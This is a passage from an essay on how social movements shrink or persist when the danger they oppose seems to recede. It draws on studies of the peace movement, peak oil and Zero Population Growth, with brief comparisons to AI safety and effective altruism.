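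Researchers have not settled how to make that judgement in advance. Kaftan (2020) applied Taylor's theory to the women's movement in Turkey and concluded that it was in abeyance, but that nobody could predict when the period would end. *Understanding the Evolution of Social Movements* describes an Australian National University project to develop criteria for whether a movement is flourishing, in abeyance or over. Until such criteria exist, historians' use of "abeyance" will depend partly on knowing that a group's cause later revived.

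In a 1999 article cited by the same ANU project, Traci Sawyers and David Meyer argued that activists who withdraw from politics in lean times miss chances to change policy. On this view, a group that concentrates on its own culture may keep its members but lose laws it could have won or defended.

At least one effective altruist has looked to this history for guidance, in a draft on the movement's online forum. The writer had searched for movements that revived after a "winter" and recommended Taylor's article, quoting passages on the party's shrinking membership, its preference for a small elite and its part in founding NOW. The writer found some of the similarities to effective altruism eerie. The search had the same bias as the theory, because it left out movements that never revived.

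The case is also hard to apply to AI safety because the party's members did not think their problem had shrunk, even though public interest had fallen and they faced a hostile public. In February 1923 a writer in *Equal Rights* argued that, in the deeper sense of liberty, women were "still in much the same position" as before they won the vote. If AI safety researchers themselves came to think the danger small, the commitment on which Taylor's theory depends would weaken.

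In that case, the better parallel is with the suffragists who stopped campaigning. Hodgkin and McClain describe an older generation who regarded the vote as the end of the struggle. Women who saw it that way had little reason to join another campaign. They were probably a large share of the members the two organisations lost, but Taylor interviewed the women who had stayed active.

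## Peace groups and peace activists as the Cold War ended

In the early 1980s several million people in North America, Western Europe and elsewhere demonstrated against nuclear weapons. The main American effort was the nuclear freeze campaign, which asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, building and deploying such weapons. It peaked around 1984. The two governments signed a treaty in December 1987 to scrap their medium-range missiles and another in July 1991 to cut their long-range weapons. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. A group of scientists uses the Doomsday Clock to show how close it thinks the world is to catastrophe. In 1991 it set the clock to 17 minutes to midnight, the furthest from midnight it has ever been.

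Peace groups could not claim to have ended the danger as the polio foundation could claim the vaccine, because much of the change came from Moscow. Meyer, in *How to Save the World*, still gives protest some of the credit. He argues that it pushed President Reagan's administration back towards arms control, which gave the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev room to continue the reforms that ended the Cold War. But even a real success was hard to claim, because campaigners had asked for far more than they got and governments rarely admit that protesters influenced them. Nuclear weapons also remained, and Meyer counts about 12,000 today.

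### The decline came first

The American peace movement was already shrinking before the Cold War ended, while the danger still looked severe. The Grassroots Peace Directory, the fullest list of American peace groups, fell from 8,800 entries in 1986 to 7,700 in 1987, a loss of one in eight, according to Colwell and Bond (1994), in *American Peace Movement Organizations*. The directory's compilers found groups largely by word of mouth, so a less thorough search may explain part of the drop. But the freeze campaign was ending at about the same time. Kleidman, in *Volunteer Activism and Professionalism in Social Movement Organizations*, dates it from 1979 to 1986. Meanwhile, the Doomsday Clock stood at three minutes to midnight from 1984 until the start of 1988.

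Meyer explains the early decline by what governments appeared to be doing. The public usually leaves nuclear policy to experts, but it takes notice when the experts disagree and the losing side appeals for outside help, as happened when arms talks broke down in the early 1980s. After talks resumed in 1985, a simple demand such as a freeze seemed less urgent, and the broad coalition behind it became harder to hold together. If Meyer is right, perceived risk fell before the movement shrank, but it fell because negotiations had resumed, years before the treaties removed any weapons.

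Others put more weight on the campaign's internal problems. Pam Solo, one of its leading staff, blamed leadership struggles, political differences and too many activities with too little direction. Kleidman, who also took part, compared the freeze with two earlier campaigns that the same core of peace organisations had launched, one against American entry into a European war (1936–37) and one against atmospheric nuclear tests (1957–63). Each time, the core organisations set up a separate body, partly because they were poorly equipped to absorb a rush of volunteers. Those bodies then struggled to keep volunteers active through political setbacks.

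These explanations are compatible, but they imply different things about the people who left. Meyer's implies that many had come to think someone was dealing with the problem. Under Solo's, a volunteer who quit in 1985 after two years of bad-tempered meetings may have feared nuclear war as much as ever. Kleidman's comparison suggests that mass campaigns of this kind are short-lived whatever happens to the threat, since none of the three lasted more than about seven years.

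### Two surveys, four years apart

The best record of what happened to the groups comes from a survey that Mary Anna Colwell ran in 1988 and repeated with Doug Bond and others in 1992. Colwell drew two samples from the 1987 directory. The first was all 492 eligible groups that had reported a yearly budget of $30,000 or more, and the second was 346 groups, a random 5% of the roughly 7,200 others. The questionnaire was returned by 272 of the larger groups and 139 of the smaller ones, or 56% and 43% of those the post office could reach. A later comparison with the directory found few differences between the groups that answered and those that did not.

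Many of these groups grew out of the campaigns of the 1980s. Of the groups that responded to a survey in 1988, 47% of the larger ones and 67% of the smaller ones had started in 1980 or later.

In 1992 the researchers went back to the 411 groups that had answered and judged that 321 still existed. After months of reminders, telephone calls and finally a much shorter questionnaire, 246 of the 321 (77%) replied.

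| | Larger groups, 1988 | Larger groups, 1992 | Smaller groups, 1988 | Smaller groups, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median individual members | 1,500 | 1,000 | 63 | 45 |
| Median yearly spending | $85,000 | $110,700 | $6,250 | $2,800 |
| Share with paid staff | 93% | 83% | 30% | 33% |

The 1992 figures cover only groups that had survived and replied, which tends to hide decline. For example, if three groups have 10, 60 and 110 members, the median is 60. If the smallest group dissolves, the median rises to 85, even though no one has joined either of the others. The survey's medians fell by about 30% even though smaller groups were more likely to dissolve, so the typical surviving group probably lost a larger share of its members than that.

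Spending is harder to interpret. Colwell and Bond estimate that $85,000 in 1988 was worth about $103,000 in 1992 dollars, so the larger groups' median rose by only about 7% in real terms, and poorer groups closing could account for that. Even so, spending held up better than membership. One reason may be that larger groups did not depend wholly on members. In 1992, 64% of them received foundation grants, compared with 16% of the smaller groups, whose median spending more than halved. Some of the largest budgets also belonged to churches or civic bodies that spent only part of the money on peace work.

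### Which groups died

By 1992, 57 of the 411 groups had certainly closed or stopped working for peace. The researchers could not reach another 33 by post or telephone and presumed that they had closed too, bringing the total to 90 groups, or 22%. That total included 51 of the 139 smaller groups (37%) but only 39 of the 272 larger ones (14%).

The figure of 22% is too low for the movement as a whole, because Colwell approached every large group but only one small group in twenty. Weighting each death rate by the number of groups of that kind in the directory gives

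(492 × 0.143 + 7,200 × 0.367) ÷ 7,692 ≈ 0.35.

By this estimate, about 35% of American peace groups disappeared in four years. The true share may have been higher, because groups already failing in 1988 were probably less likely to fill in a long questionnaire.

Voluntary groups often fold even when nothing has happened to their cause, so these rates need a comparison. Kim (2012), in *Resource Mobilization and Organizational Mortality in the North Carolina Environmental Movement, 2003-2009*, found that 35 of 177 environmental groups became inactive over seven years, or about 3% a year. The larger peace groups folded at a rate of nearly 4% a year, and the smaller ones at nearly 11%. The comparison is rough because the causes and decades differ, and more than half of the environmental groups had paid staff. Still, it suggests that the end of the Cold War was much less likely to close established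 organisations than small local ones.

In 1995, Bob Edwards and Sam Marullo, two members of the survey team, published the main study of why these groups disbanded. They compared what the disbanded and surviving groups had reported about themselves in 1988. Small groups were more likely to disband, as were those that lacked legitimacy, meaning acceptance by the public and officials as a proper body to speak on the subject. Age also mattered. A new group can run for a while on its founders' enthusiasm and starting money. The risk rises if these run out before it has built the habits and reputation to replace them, a pattern sociologists call the liability of adolescence. Groups formed at the height of the freeze campaign were reaching that age as public interest faded.

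The reasons groups closed also varied with the kind of group. Small local groups tended to close if they lacked a minimum of money and formal structure. Yet according to Kim, small groups with some paid staff closed more often than those run only by volunteers, which Edwards and Marullo had not expected. A likely reason is that a group with an employee must find the salary every month, even when donors lose interest, whereas volunteers can let a group sit idle at almost no cost. Kim also reports that groups that lobbied state and local government were more likely to survive, while those that worked in party elections were less likely to.

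Among national organisations, those with a broad view of peace survived better than those with a narrow one. Avoiding public ties to bodies that might damage their standing also helped them survive. The advantage of breadth fits Zald and Ash's prediction that a group with a specific aim is more likely to vanish once events overtake it. But only 39 of the larger groups closed, and only some of those were national organisations, so the finding rests on few closures. Groups with broad aims may also have had other strengths that kept them going, such as older ties to churches.

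### Broader aims and fewer newcomers

Colwell and Bond asked each group to name its three most important goals. The shares that included the following goals changed considerably between the surveys:

| Goal | Larger groups, 1988 | Larger groups, 1992 | Smaller groups, 1988 | Smaller groups, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms control agreement with the Soviet Union | 15% | 3% | 14% | 2% |
| Eliminating nuclear weapons worldwide | 16% | 9% | 22% | 7% |
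| Protecting the environment | 6% | 15% | 8% | 19% |
| Promoting social justice | 31% | 30% | 26% | 39% |

Part of this shift comes from the questionnaire. The 1992 version offered sixteen new goals, and 23% of the larger groups put one of them, cutting military spending, in their top three. The older goals would have been chosen less often even if no group had changed its priorities. Group closures also contributed to the shift. If a group that wanted only an arms control treaty closed in 1990, the share of groups with that goal fell without any group adopting a new one.

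A separate question avoids the problem of crowding, because groups could mark as many major goals as they liked. Among larger groups, 46% counted the worldwide elimination of nuclear weapons as a major goal in 1988, and 49% did in 1992. The share for the environment rose from 21% to 40%, and the share for social justice from 55% to 71%. The typical large surviving group seems to have kept its old aim and added others, a milder change than the goal succession of the polio foundation, which replaced its main aim. Among smaller groups, the share for nuclear weapons fell from 59% to 43%. Only seven groups told the researchers in 1992 that they did not belong to the peace movement or had moved away from it.

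Marullo, Ron Pagnucco and Jackie Smith used the same surveys to study how groups presented the problem of peace. In the freeze years the message was short enough for a placard and concerned two governments and one remedy. By 1992 the surviving groups talked more about the whole international system, the ties between countries and the social causes of war. They gave broader diagnoses and called for deeper changes to society. Marullo and his colleagues called these messages "retention frames" because they suited people who were already committed and wanted a fuller account of what was wrong. Newcomers would find them harder to understand and act on. A group that has lost its casual supporters can therefore end up addressing the members it still has and attracting even fewer new ones.

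The groups' activities fit this account. The share of larger groups that canvassed door to door, one of the few ways to meet people who don't already agree, fell from 20% in 1988 to 8% in 1992. The share that visited members of Congress fell from 70% to 52%. Although the groups' message had become more radical, the share that took part in civil disobedience also fell, from 27% to 17%.

The change in message may also reflect a shift towards pacifism within the groups. On a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true), the larger groups' average answer to whether they opposed all wars rose from 3.8 to 4.2, and the smaller groups' from 4.2 to 4.6. Leaders may have moved towards pacifism to please their core members, but the average would also rise if people who cared only about nuclear weapons drifted away and lifelong pacifists stayed. Pacifists had sustained the American peace movement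 before. Quakers and Mennonites gave it continuity over centuries, and three officially pacifist organisations had been at its core since the First World War. Pacifists objected to war itself, so most of their reasons for objecting remained after one hostile government collapsed.

### How a person leaves

*Understanding the Death of Social Movement Organizations* (2014) distinguishes between people leaving, ideas shifting, activities changing and institutions closing when a movement declines. The American surveys are informative about institutions, ideas and activities, but much less so about people, because a fall in a group's membership doesn't show why anyone left.

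Bert Klandermans, a Dutch social psychologist, studied why people left the large Dutch peace movement that had fought NATO's plan to station American cruise missiles in the Netherlands. He described leaving as a three-part process. First, the rewards of taking part become too small, perhaps because meetings are dull or success looks remote. Commitment can keep a member involved through such a period, out of loyalty to friends, a sense of duty or the feeling of having put in too much to stop. If commitment declines as well, the member starts to think about leaving. Finally, an event such as a quarrel, a house move or a badly attended march prompts the member to leave.

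Falling rewards and commitment shrink the margin for staying in the earlier inequality (B + T + P > A), and the triggering event removes the rest. The person may then sincerely blame the trigger, such as a new baby, even though fading fear had already made them likely to leave.

Many people leave without ever deciding to. *Disengaging from political activism* (Simiti, 2024), a review of the research, describes Klandermans's distinction between active exit and passive defection. A branch treasurer has to resign, but someone who signs petitions and goes to an occasional march can stop without anyone recording it. Simiti notes that the most visible leavers are "apostates", who become public opponents of their old organisation, while the vast majority go unnoticed. Former members' memoirs and newspaper interviews therefore probably overrepresent people who left in anger or after changing their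 beliefs.

Absence is also weak evidence that someone has stopped believing in the cause. In *Potentials, Networks, Motivations, and Barriers*, Klandermans and Oegema (1987) examined who took part in a mass demonstration against the missiles. Of their sample, 74% opposed the missiles and only 4% went to the demonstration. Even if everyone who went was an opponent, about 95% of opponents stayed away. They gave four reasons for not taking part: a person may lack sympathy for the movement, never have received an appeal to join in, not feel motivated, or meet a practical obstacle. Only the first concerns what the person believes about the cause.

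In 1994 the same two researchers published a study of the Dutch movement's 1985 national petition against the missiles. They separated erosion, in which supporters lose their willingness to act, from nonconversion, in which willing supporters still do not act. A campaign that confuses the two will waste effort, perhaps by arguing with supporters who need only a reminder or by sending reminders to people who have changed their minds.

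The Dutch case also shows that a movement can decline while the threat it opposes grows. In November 1985 the government agreed to accept the missiles, despite more than three million signatures against them. Activists who gave up in the following year had suffered a defeat and had good reason to expect the missiles. The superpower treaty that made the deployment unnecessary came two years after the government's decision.

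### Where the leavers go

Klandermans followed Dutch activists through the decline of their movement and sorted them into persisters (who stayed), shifters (who took up other causes) and terminators (who gave up activism). Shifters and terminators would both be missing from a peace group's membership list, so the list alone would not show whether a body of committed people still existed.

In a 2012 book, the sociologist Catherine Corrigall-Brown identified a further possibility, that people stop for a time and then come back. She called this "individual abeyance", applying to individuals the idea that Taylor applied to a movement, and distinguished it from persisting, transferring to other organisations and leaving for good. She used an American survey that followed people from their last year of high school in 1965 until 1997, interviewing them several times. Because the survey began with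 ordinary school pupils, it avoids the survivorship bias of a poll of current members. However, it covers many kinds of protest, so it cannot show how people react when one particular threat recedes.

Researchers need a long gap between interviews to tell a pause from a permanent exit. Someone who dropped out at 30 when her children were small and returned at 45 would count as a terminator in any study that ended when she was 40. An observer of the peace movement in 1992 would have had trouble telling the two apart, because many of those who had left since the freeze had been gone for less than eight years.

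### Changed minds and changed lives

People who leave because of work, family or lost friends might return if their circumstances changed, but people who leave because they have decided that the danger was slight would need new evidence. In the sum, a demanding job or a child raises A, the departure of friends lowers T, and a change of mind about the danger lowers B.

Full-time jobs, marriage and children do not reliably predict whether people leave activism, though researchers long expected them to pull people out by taking up their time. Simiti finds that such commitments reduce activism in some studies, increase it in others and make no difference in still others. This is partly because the studies cover very different activities, from volunteering to protest that carries a risk of prison. People also differ in how well they balance their commitments. James Downton and Paul Wehr found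 that some long-term peace activists had become skilled at fitting activism around the rest of their lives.

Downton and Wehr put more weight on bonds, arguing that commitment grows with an activist's attachment to the organisation, its leaders, its beliefs and the other members. Their evidence comes mainly from people who stayed, who may remember their friendships more warmly than those who left would. But Simiti cites research by Rickard Sandell which found that when activists drop out, the remaining members become more likely to leave too, especially if the leavers were their friends.

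It is hard to count the people who left because the threat had faded when some members left because their friends did. In a hypothetical local group of ten friends in 1989, two decide that nuclear war has become unlikely and stop coming. Three others still worry about it, but enjoy the meetings less without their friends and leave within a year. An exit survey would show two departures due to a change of belief and three due to lost ties, even though all five would have stayed if the threat had not receded. The direct effect of falling perceived risk can therefore be much smaller than its total effect.

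Activism also fades more readily when it has little connection with a person's family, studies or work. Most peace activists were volunteers with unrelated jobs, so they were more likely to drop out for this reason than paid AI safety researchers are.

Some people who leave a movement keep all their beliefs. Robert White traced the lives of members of Provisional Sinn Féin, the Irish republican party, and found some who left because their lives no longer had room for it, stayed fully committed to the cause, and later came back. Other people join a group because they share its politics and leave because of bad personal relationships inside it. In both cases, a fall in membership would overstate the loss of belief.

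### Freedom Summer and the habit of activism

The best-known study of what activists do afterwards concerns civil rights. In the summer of 1964, about a thousand volunteers, most of them college students, went to Mississippi to register Black voters in a campaign called Freedom Summer. White supremacists murdered three campaigners near the start. The sociologist Doug McAdam found the original application forms of 720 people who went and 241 who applied but did not go. The two groups made an unusually good comparison because both had cared enough to apply.

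McAdam looked for the applicants some twenty years later. According to Kirkus Reviews, he questioned more than a third of the volunteers. He concluded that the summer had radicalised them and laid the basis for a national network of activists, from which the student, antiwar and women's movements of the following years emerged. In Klandermans's terms, many volunteers became shifters, who took their friends, skills and outlook into other causes after their fixed-term project ended.

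The volunteers McAdam could trace two decades later were probably those who had kept in touch with other activists, so the study may overstate how many stayed active. The parallel with the peace movement is also limited because most Black people in Mississippi still could not vote when the volunteers went home in August 1964, and nobody could credibly have claimed that the problem had been exaggerated. The volunteers' experience is therefore better evidence that commitment can move between related causes than that it survives after a threat fades.

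Not every demanding period of service has this result. McAdam later studied Teach For America, a programme that places new graduates as teachers in poor schools, and lectured on the "curious contrast" between its effects and those of Freedom Summer, according to Hamilton College's *Doug McAdam Speaks on the Civic Effects of Teach for America*. Freedom Summer's volunteers had shared danger and political purpose in a small group, at a time when several other movements were about to form. Former activists who do not join another movement are not necessarily indifferent to the cause they left. They still tend to choose lives that fit their old values, and Simiti's review mentions teaching and the caring professions as common choices.

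### A new war in 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The United States sent troops to the Persian Gulf and went to war the following January. The surviving peace groups faced a new threat just as the old one was disappearing, and the 1992 survey asked them about both. On the scale from 0 to 6, larger groups gave an average of 4.2 to the statement that the Gulf War had had a major impact on them, and 3.3 to the same statement about events in the Soviet bloc. The smaller groups' averages were 4.3 and 3.2.

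This counts against the idea that the end of the Cold War explains everything that happened to the peace movement, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The Gulf War was more recent, and a group could report a major impact whether it had gained or lost members. Most importantly, groups that had closed because of the Soviet collapse could not answer in 1992. The averages therefore describe only groups that survived, many of which had never focused on the Soviet Union. Some had spent the 1980s opposing American intervention in Central America.

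The surviving groups were more active against the Gulf War in January 1991 than they had been against the sending of troops in August 1990. Colwell and Bond suggest that in August the movement was not yet mobilised enough for most groups even to oppose the deployment formally. About a third of the surviving groups had members at the national demonstration in Washington. Among groups that could estimate their turnout, the median was 25 members for larger groups and 10 for smaller ones. Even with fewer members than in 1988, a group that opposed all wars could still call on them at short notice, whereas a group that had existed only to win a treaty with the Soviet Union had no similar reason to bring its people back.

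## Peak oil and overpopulation: two forecasts of scarcity revised

The main threat that the peace groups of the 1980s campaigned against receded because the Soviet government changed course and then collapsed. Two other American movements had warned of shortages, one of oil and the other of food and resources for a growing population. These shortages did not arrive as forecast, and many people came to think them less serious or much further off, though no treaty or vaccine had removed either danger. The peak oil movement of the 2000s largely broke up. Zero Population Growth, founded in 1968, lost about two thirds of its members within five years but still exists under another name.

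### Why people expected oil to run short

The modern peak oil movement grew out of an article that two petroleum geologists, Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère, published in *Scientific American* in March 1998. Campbell coined the term "peak oil" for the moment when world oil production reaches its highest rate. He reasoned that oil is limited and companies drain the large, easy deposits first. They then spend more to get poorer oil, until new wells no longer make up for the decline of old ones and total output falls. Campbell expected conventional oil, the kind that flows readily from a well, to peak before 2010. The writer Richard Heinberg, who spent years spreading the warning, recalls in Resilience's *After the Peak* (2015) that he and others expected a series of economic shocks to devastate industrial societies unless countries had already cut their oil use sharply.

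The geological part of this argument was stronger than the economic part. In Resilience's *Why the Peak Oil Movement Failed* (2016), another veteran, John Michael Greer, writes that most of the movement assumed geology would set the pace of extraction, so prices would climb steeply once output peaked. Instead, prices swung up and down. When oil became expensive, consumers used less and companies hurried to open deposits that had been too costly to exploit, which pushed the price back down. Below about $80 a barrel, many of those deposits lost money and closed, consumers used more, and the price recovered.

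High prices also paid for new sources of supply. According to Heinberg, conventional output began to drift lower in 2005, slightly earlier than Campbell had forecast, and several years of record prices followed. Those prices encouraged American companies to develop tight oil, which is trapped in shale and other dense rock until drillers fracture it. By early 2015, the supply of oil exceeded demand. Laherrère had argued that high prices would bring in unconventional fuels and delay the peak for all liquid fuels until about 2015. Heinberg thought that date was nearly right and expected the tight oil boom to end around 2016. American output dipped that year but soon recovered, and by 2018 it had passed the record set in 1970.

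### The people who prepared for collapse

In 2011, Matthew Schneider-Mayerson, then a doctoral student in American studies, began surveying followers of the peak oil movement, who believed that an oil shortage would soon bring down industrial society. *National Decline as the End of the World* (Schneider-Mayerson, 2013) estimated that more than 200,000 Americans had adopted the movement's ideas between 2005 and 2010. The movement had a few supporters in government, including Roscoe Bartlett, a Republican congressman who founded a Peak Oil Caucus with a Democratic colleague in 2005. But most followers expected little from politics and prepared privately for collapse.

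The surveys drew about 1,000 and 600 answers. Frank Kaminski describes in a review, Resilience's *Peak Oil* (2017), how Schneider-Mayerson found his respondents. Two popular bloggers posted links. One was James Howard Kunstler, whose bestseller *The Long Emergency* (2005) had introduced many readers to the subject. The other was Kathy McMahon, a psychologist who called herself "Peak Shrink" and wrote for people distressed by what they had learned. Between 75% and 80% of those who answered were men and about 90% were white. They tended to be middle-aged, educated and liberal. Many had already changed how they lived:

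| Preparation | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Stockpiled goods | Nearly 75% |
| Drove less | 53% |
| Bought a more fuel-efficient car | 32% |
| Changed occupation | About 20% |
| Did nothing | 11% |

The movement probably produced far fewer than 40,000 new careers, the number implied if a fifth of 200,000 people had changed occupation. Someone who had only skimmed a magazine article about oil was unlikely to be reading Kunstler's blog years later, and even less likely to fill in a questionnaire there. People who had bought land or left a job had more to tell. Many had stopped discussing the subject with friends and relatives who thought them cranks, and welcomed a chance to describe their lives. Some would have changed occupation anyway, since the period included a deep recession.

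Even so, the surveys show that a forecast can lead some people to make expensive and lasting changes. They offer much less evidence about what those people did when the forecast weakened. Nobody seems to have asked them later how many sold the land or returned to their old work. A person who had retrained as a farmer might have stayed on the farm because moving back would be costly, whatever they now thought about oil.

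Most followers knew one another only online. In terms of the earlier inequality (B + T + P > A), they had a strong belief, weak ties and no salary from the movement. Once their belief weakened or they grew bored with it, they had few other reasons to keep reading.

### Where the peak oil groups went

In *Peak Oil*, Schneider-Mayerson (2015) dates the movement from 2004 to 2011. The fall in oil prices that Heinberg described came more than three years later, so the glut cannot explain why the movement first declined, although it probably made a revival harder. The movement may have declined because oil prices had risen steeply and then crashed in 2008 without the collapse that followers expected, or because people can stay anxious about an approaching disaster for only so long. The American peace movement had also begun to shrink before the events that seemed to explain its decline.

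Greer's article for Resilience gives the fullest account of what was left by late 2016. The American branch of the Association for the Study of Peak Oil and Gas (ASPO-USA) had once held conferences in Washington that members of Congress attended, but these had stopped and the organisation seemed dormant. The Oil Drum, one of the two most influential peak oil websites, had closed, though its old pages were still online. The other, Energy Bulletin, had passed to the Post Carbon Institute, a small research and campaigning organisation, which renamed it Resilience and widened its coverage. Greer thought the institute had largely dropped peak oil for "generic liberal environmentalism". The Transition movement, which helped towns plan for life with less oil, still existed but had stopped developing. A former regular at The Oil Drum ran a smaller site, Peak Oil Barrel, that still focused on peak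 oil.

Heinberg is the clearest example of someone moving to climate work. In 2015 he wrote that the task had changed from warning people about oil to helping communities withstand shocks, adapt to climate change and build an energy supply without carbon emissions. He was a senior fellow of the Post Carbon Institute for nearly twenty years and died in July 2026. His monthly newsletter began in 1992, six years before Campbell and Laherrère's article. He therefore had an audience and a wider set of concerns before peak oil became a cause, which made the change of subject fairly easy. A follower whose only link to environmental work was an online forum about oil would have found the change harder.

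### "Depletion never sleeps"

Greer and Heinberg both thought the movement had failed, but they blamed different things. Heinberg wrote that it had been at a disadvantage because economists insisted that other fuels could always replace oil, and governments believed them. Campaigners spent most of their effort trying to get a hearing. He still thought the work worthwhile, because a few million people had understood the message and at least tens of thousands had changed their lives.

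Greer was more critical of his own movement. He agreed that failed predictions had hurt it but did not think they were fatal, since economists and political pundits often keep their audiences after being badly wrong. He thought more harm came from how campaigners acted on the predictions. They assumed that events would soon force governments to take notice, so they neglected to win over the public or build a base of small donors. ASPO-USA opened a lobbying office with a paid director before it had secured long-term money. Transition groups tried to get town governments to adopt plans before the crisis became impossible to ignore, but it never did. Greer had argued as early as April 2007 that economic forces would upset the forecasts. He says organisations ignored such warnings because they had invested so much in the prediction and in the recognition they expected it to bring.

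Neither man accepted that the danger had been imaginary. "Depletion never sleeps," Greer wrote, quoting an oil industry saying. Both argued that fracking and tar sands had postponed the problem at a high cost. A central part of Greer's case is net energy, the energy left after extracting and processing a fuel. If producers use the energy in one barrel of oil to obtain 20, then 95 of every 100 barrels are left for everyone else. If the same energy later yields only four barrels, the useful supply falls to 82.5 barrels even when production rises to 110.

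This defends the claim that oil is finite and gets harder to extract, but it does much less to support the claim that had drawn people into the movement, that industrial society would soon collapse. Heinberg also quoted a fellow campaigner's remark that people would probably remember the peak as a time of glut, because output would be at its highest then. Output is highest at the peak by definition, but this reasoning makes it hard for either a shortage or a glut to count against the theory. Veterans could therefore keep their belief, but newcomers had little reason to adopt it when petrol was cheap and they had no date to prepare for.

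### The forecast in "The Population Bomb"

Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford University, published *The Population Bomb* in 1968. The world's population was growing by roughly 2% a year, a rate at which it would double in about 35 years, and Ehrlich thought food production could not keep up. ISR's *Fifty years of change in population studies* quotes his prediction that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people will starve to death". The book sold more than two million copies, according to The Conversation, and Ehrlich appeared over 20 times on *The Tonight Show*, a popular television programme.

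The famines did not happen on anything like that scale. Deseret News (2026) reports that world population rose from 3.5 billion in 1968 to about 8.1 billion, while deaths from large famines fell dramatically. Ehrlich later said he had meant his forecasts as scenarios and regretted presenting them as predictions, according to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles campaign groups.

Ehrlich, the lawyer Richard Bowers and the entomologist Charles Remington founded Zero Population Growth (ZPG) to persuade Americans to have smaller families for the sake of the environment, a narrower goal than preventing world famine. Its slogan was "Stop at two". Remington later said the founders confined it to the United States because they did not want North Americans telling people elsewhere what to do. Ehrlich added that white middle-class Americans used more than their share of resources and so should limit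 their families first.

The group's own anniversary history, ZPG (1998), attributes its largest surge in membership to Ehrlich giving out its name and address on *The Tonight Show*. Students at Yale covered the noticeboards with posters showing only the letters ZPG, waited two weeks, then announced a meeting, and had 200 members within a week. At its peak the organisation had more than 100 chapters, according to Time's *Here’s When Americans Really Started to Panic About Overpopulation* (2016). *Malthus at the Movies* (Olszynko-Gryn and Ellis, 2018) examines two Hollywood films, from 1972 and 1973, set in a crowded and polluted future.

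### A goal that seemed to have been met

American women had been having fewer children for eleven years when ZPG was founded, though its campaign may have contributed to the later decline. Time reported that the average fell from 3.8 children per family in 1957 to 2.08 in the early 1970s, and attributed the fall to the contraceptive pill, worries about the environment, the cost of education and economic pressure. By 1975 the American rate was 1.8 children per woman, below the roughly 2.1 needed for each generation to replace itself in a country with modern medicine.

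A population keeps growing for a time after fertility falls to replacement level, because earlier, larger families have left it with many young people. Demographers call this momentum. Suppose a country has 100 children, 80 parents and 60 grandparents, or 240 people, and each generation from now on has as many children as it has members. When today's children are parents, there will be 100 children, 100 parents and 80 grandparents, or 280 people. A generation later there will be 300, a quarter more than at the start.

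Many Americans missed the distinction. *Group Size and Contributions to Collective Action*, the sociologist Tillock's 1976 dissertation on ZPG, observed that many people thought the country had already reached zero growth, and that members might therefore conclude the group no longer needed them. Environmental leaders who understood population momentum also relaxed. Senator Gaylord Nelson, who founded Earth Day, recalled that he and others had expected growth to be winding down by the end of the century. His account appears in an article republished by NumbersUSA, which campaigns for lower immigration.

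ZPG's membership peaked in 1971, just before fertility reached replacement level, and then dropped sharply:

| Period | Members |
|---|---|
| 1971 | 37,000 |
| 1975–76 | About 12,000 |
| 1998 | More than 55,000 |
| Recent years | More than 30,000 |

The first two figures come from Tillock, who worked with the organisation's membership lists. The 1998 figure comes from ZPG's history, which states that ZPG "has grown and grown" and leaves out the fall to 12,000. There are no figures for the two decades after 1976, so the low point may have come later.

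### Who stayed with ZPG in 1975

Unlike the studies of the polio foundation and the peace movement, Tillock's survey allows a rough estimate of how many members stayed. She sent questionnaires to about 370 members on the August 1975 lists, and two thirds of those who answered had belonged since 1971. If that held for all 12,000 members, about 8,000 remained of the 37,000 on the rolls at the peak, or 22%. This is equivalent to losing nearly a third each year for four years. The true share who stayed may have been lower, because Tillock deliberately sampled many chapter leaders and because committed members were more likely to reply.

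Some of these people would have left regardless of the birth rate. Surveys by Larry Barnett in 1970 and 1971 found that almost half of ZPG's members were students and that only 5–10% were active in a chapter. Students graduate and move, and inactive members can leave by forgetting to renew their subscriptions. The wider environmental movement also became less visible after 1971, and critics had begun to attack Ehrlich. Court rulings in 1972 and 1973 gave unmarried people the right to contraceptives and legalised abortion, two changes ZPG had campaigned for. Worry about population growth fell, the cause lost its novelty and ZPG achieved some of its aims, all within about three years, so we cannot tell from the membership figures how much each contributed to the decline.

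More than 87% of those who stayed said their most important reason for belonging was a benefit to society, such as preventing overpopulation. Two thirds never went to a meeting. Pressure from friends mattered little, although many valued the information ZPG sent them, often because they could use it to persuade others. One member wrote, "It's better than doing nothing." ZPG kept thousands of members who mostly never met, unlike the small group of close friends emphasised in Taylor's study of the women's movement. It asked very little of them, so even a modest belief was enough to justify $15 a year.

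Tillock spoke at length with one former member but did not survey others. He had chaired a chapter and dropped out after a power struggle in which, he said, the losing leaders were treated shabbily. He still gave speeches in favour of population control and supported another organisation. John Tanton, whom Tillock thanks among ZPG's staff and directors, also remained concerned about population growth after leaving ZPG's work, and went on to found a national group that campaigned to reduce immigration.

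### From "Stop at two" to Population Connection

ZPG gained a new source of support while its membership was low. In 1975 it began a programme to teach schoolchildren about population, funded at first by a government grant and later by members and foundations (Population Connection, 2025). In 1978 Ehrlich and his wife Anne urged ZPG to include population momentum in school lessons and warned members that they were "in for a long battle". Population Connection's *Celebrating 50 Years of Population Education* (2025) quotes that advice and reports that the programme now reaches about three million pupils a year. The programme has a staff of 13 and nearly 700 volunteer trainers.

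ZPG's message also broadened. In 1970 a writer in its newsletter had already asked whether "Stop at two" was so simple that it was a cop-out. By the mid-1970s the organisation's goals included land use, energy and mineral resources, and by 1998 it was campaigning on suburban sprawl, health insurance that covered contraception, and American aid for family planning abroad. One article in the anniversary issue argued that population growth was the root cause of road rage. Some of these subjects kept Americans' attention on population after their families had become small. Others shifted attention to countries where families were still large, which the founders had once meant to leave alone. Population Connection now supports more than 20 groups in Latin America, Africa and Asia, according to its *Our Mission and Goals*.

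The name Zero Population Growth (ZPG) became a problem for the group in the 1990s. *Whatever Happened to “ZPG?”* (Starkey, 2017) reports that a 1994 United Nations conference in Cairo turned opinion against population targets and towards women's health and rights. Some people hearing the name for the first time thought the group wanted zero people. Schools hesitated to invite its trainers, and meetings with members of Congress became harder to get. The group renamed itself Population Connection in 2002, after focus groups with members.

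Population Connection promised in the fortieth-anniversary issue of *The Reporter* (2008) that its pursuit of zero population growth "will not change". Unlike the polio foundation, which went through goal succession, ZPG kept its aim but changed where the aim applied, how it justified the aim and whom it asked to act. By contrast, the rival organisation NPG (2025), in a paper on why ZPG missed its goal, blames immigration for the continued growth of the American population.

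### Why ZPG lasted longer

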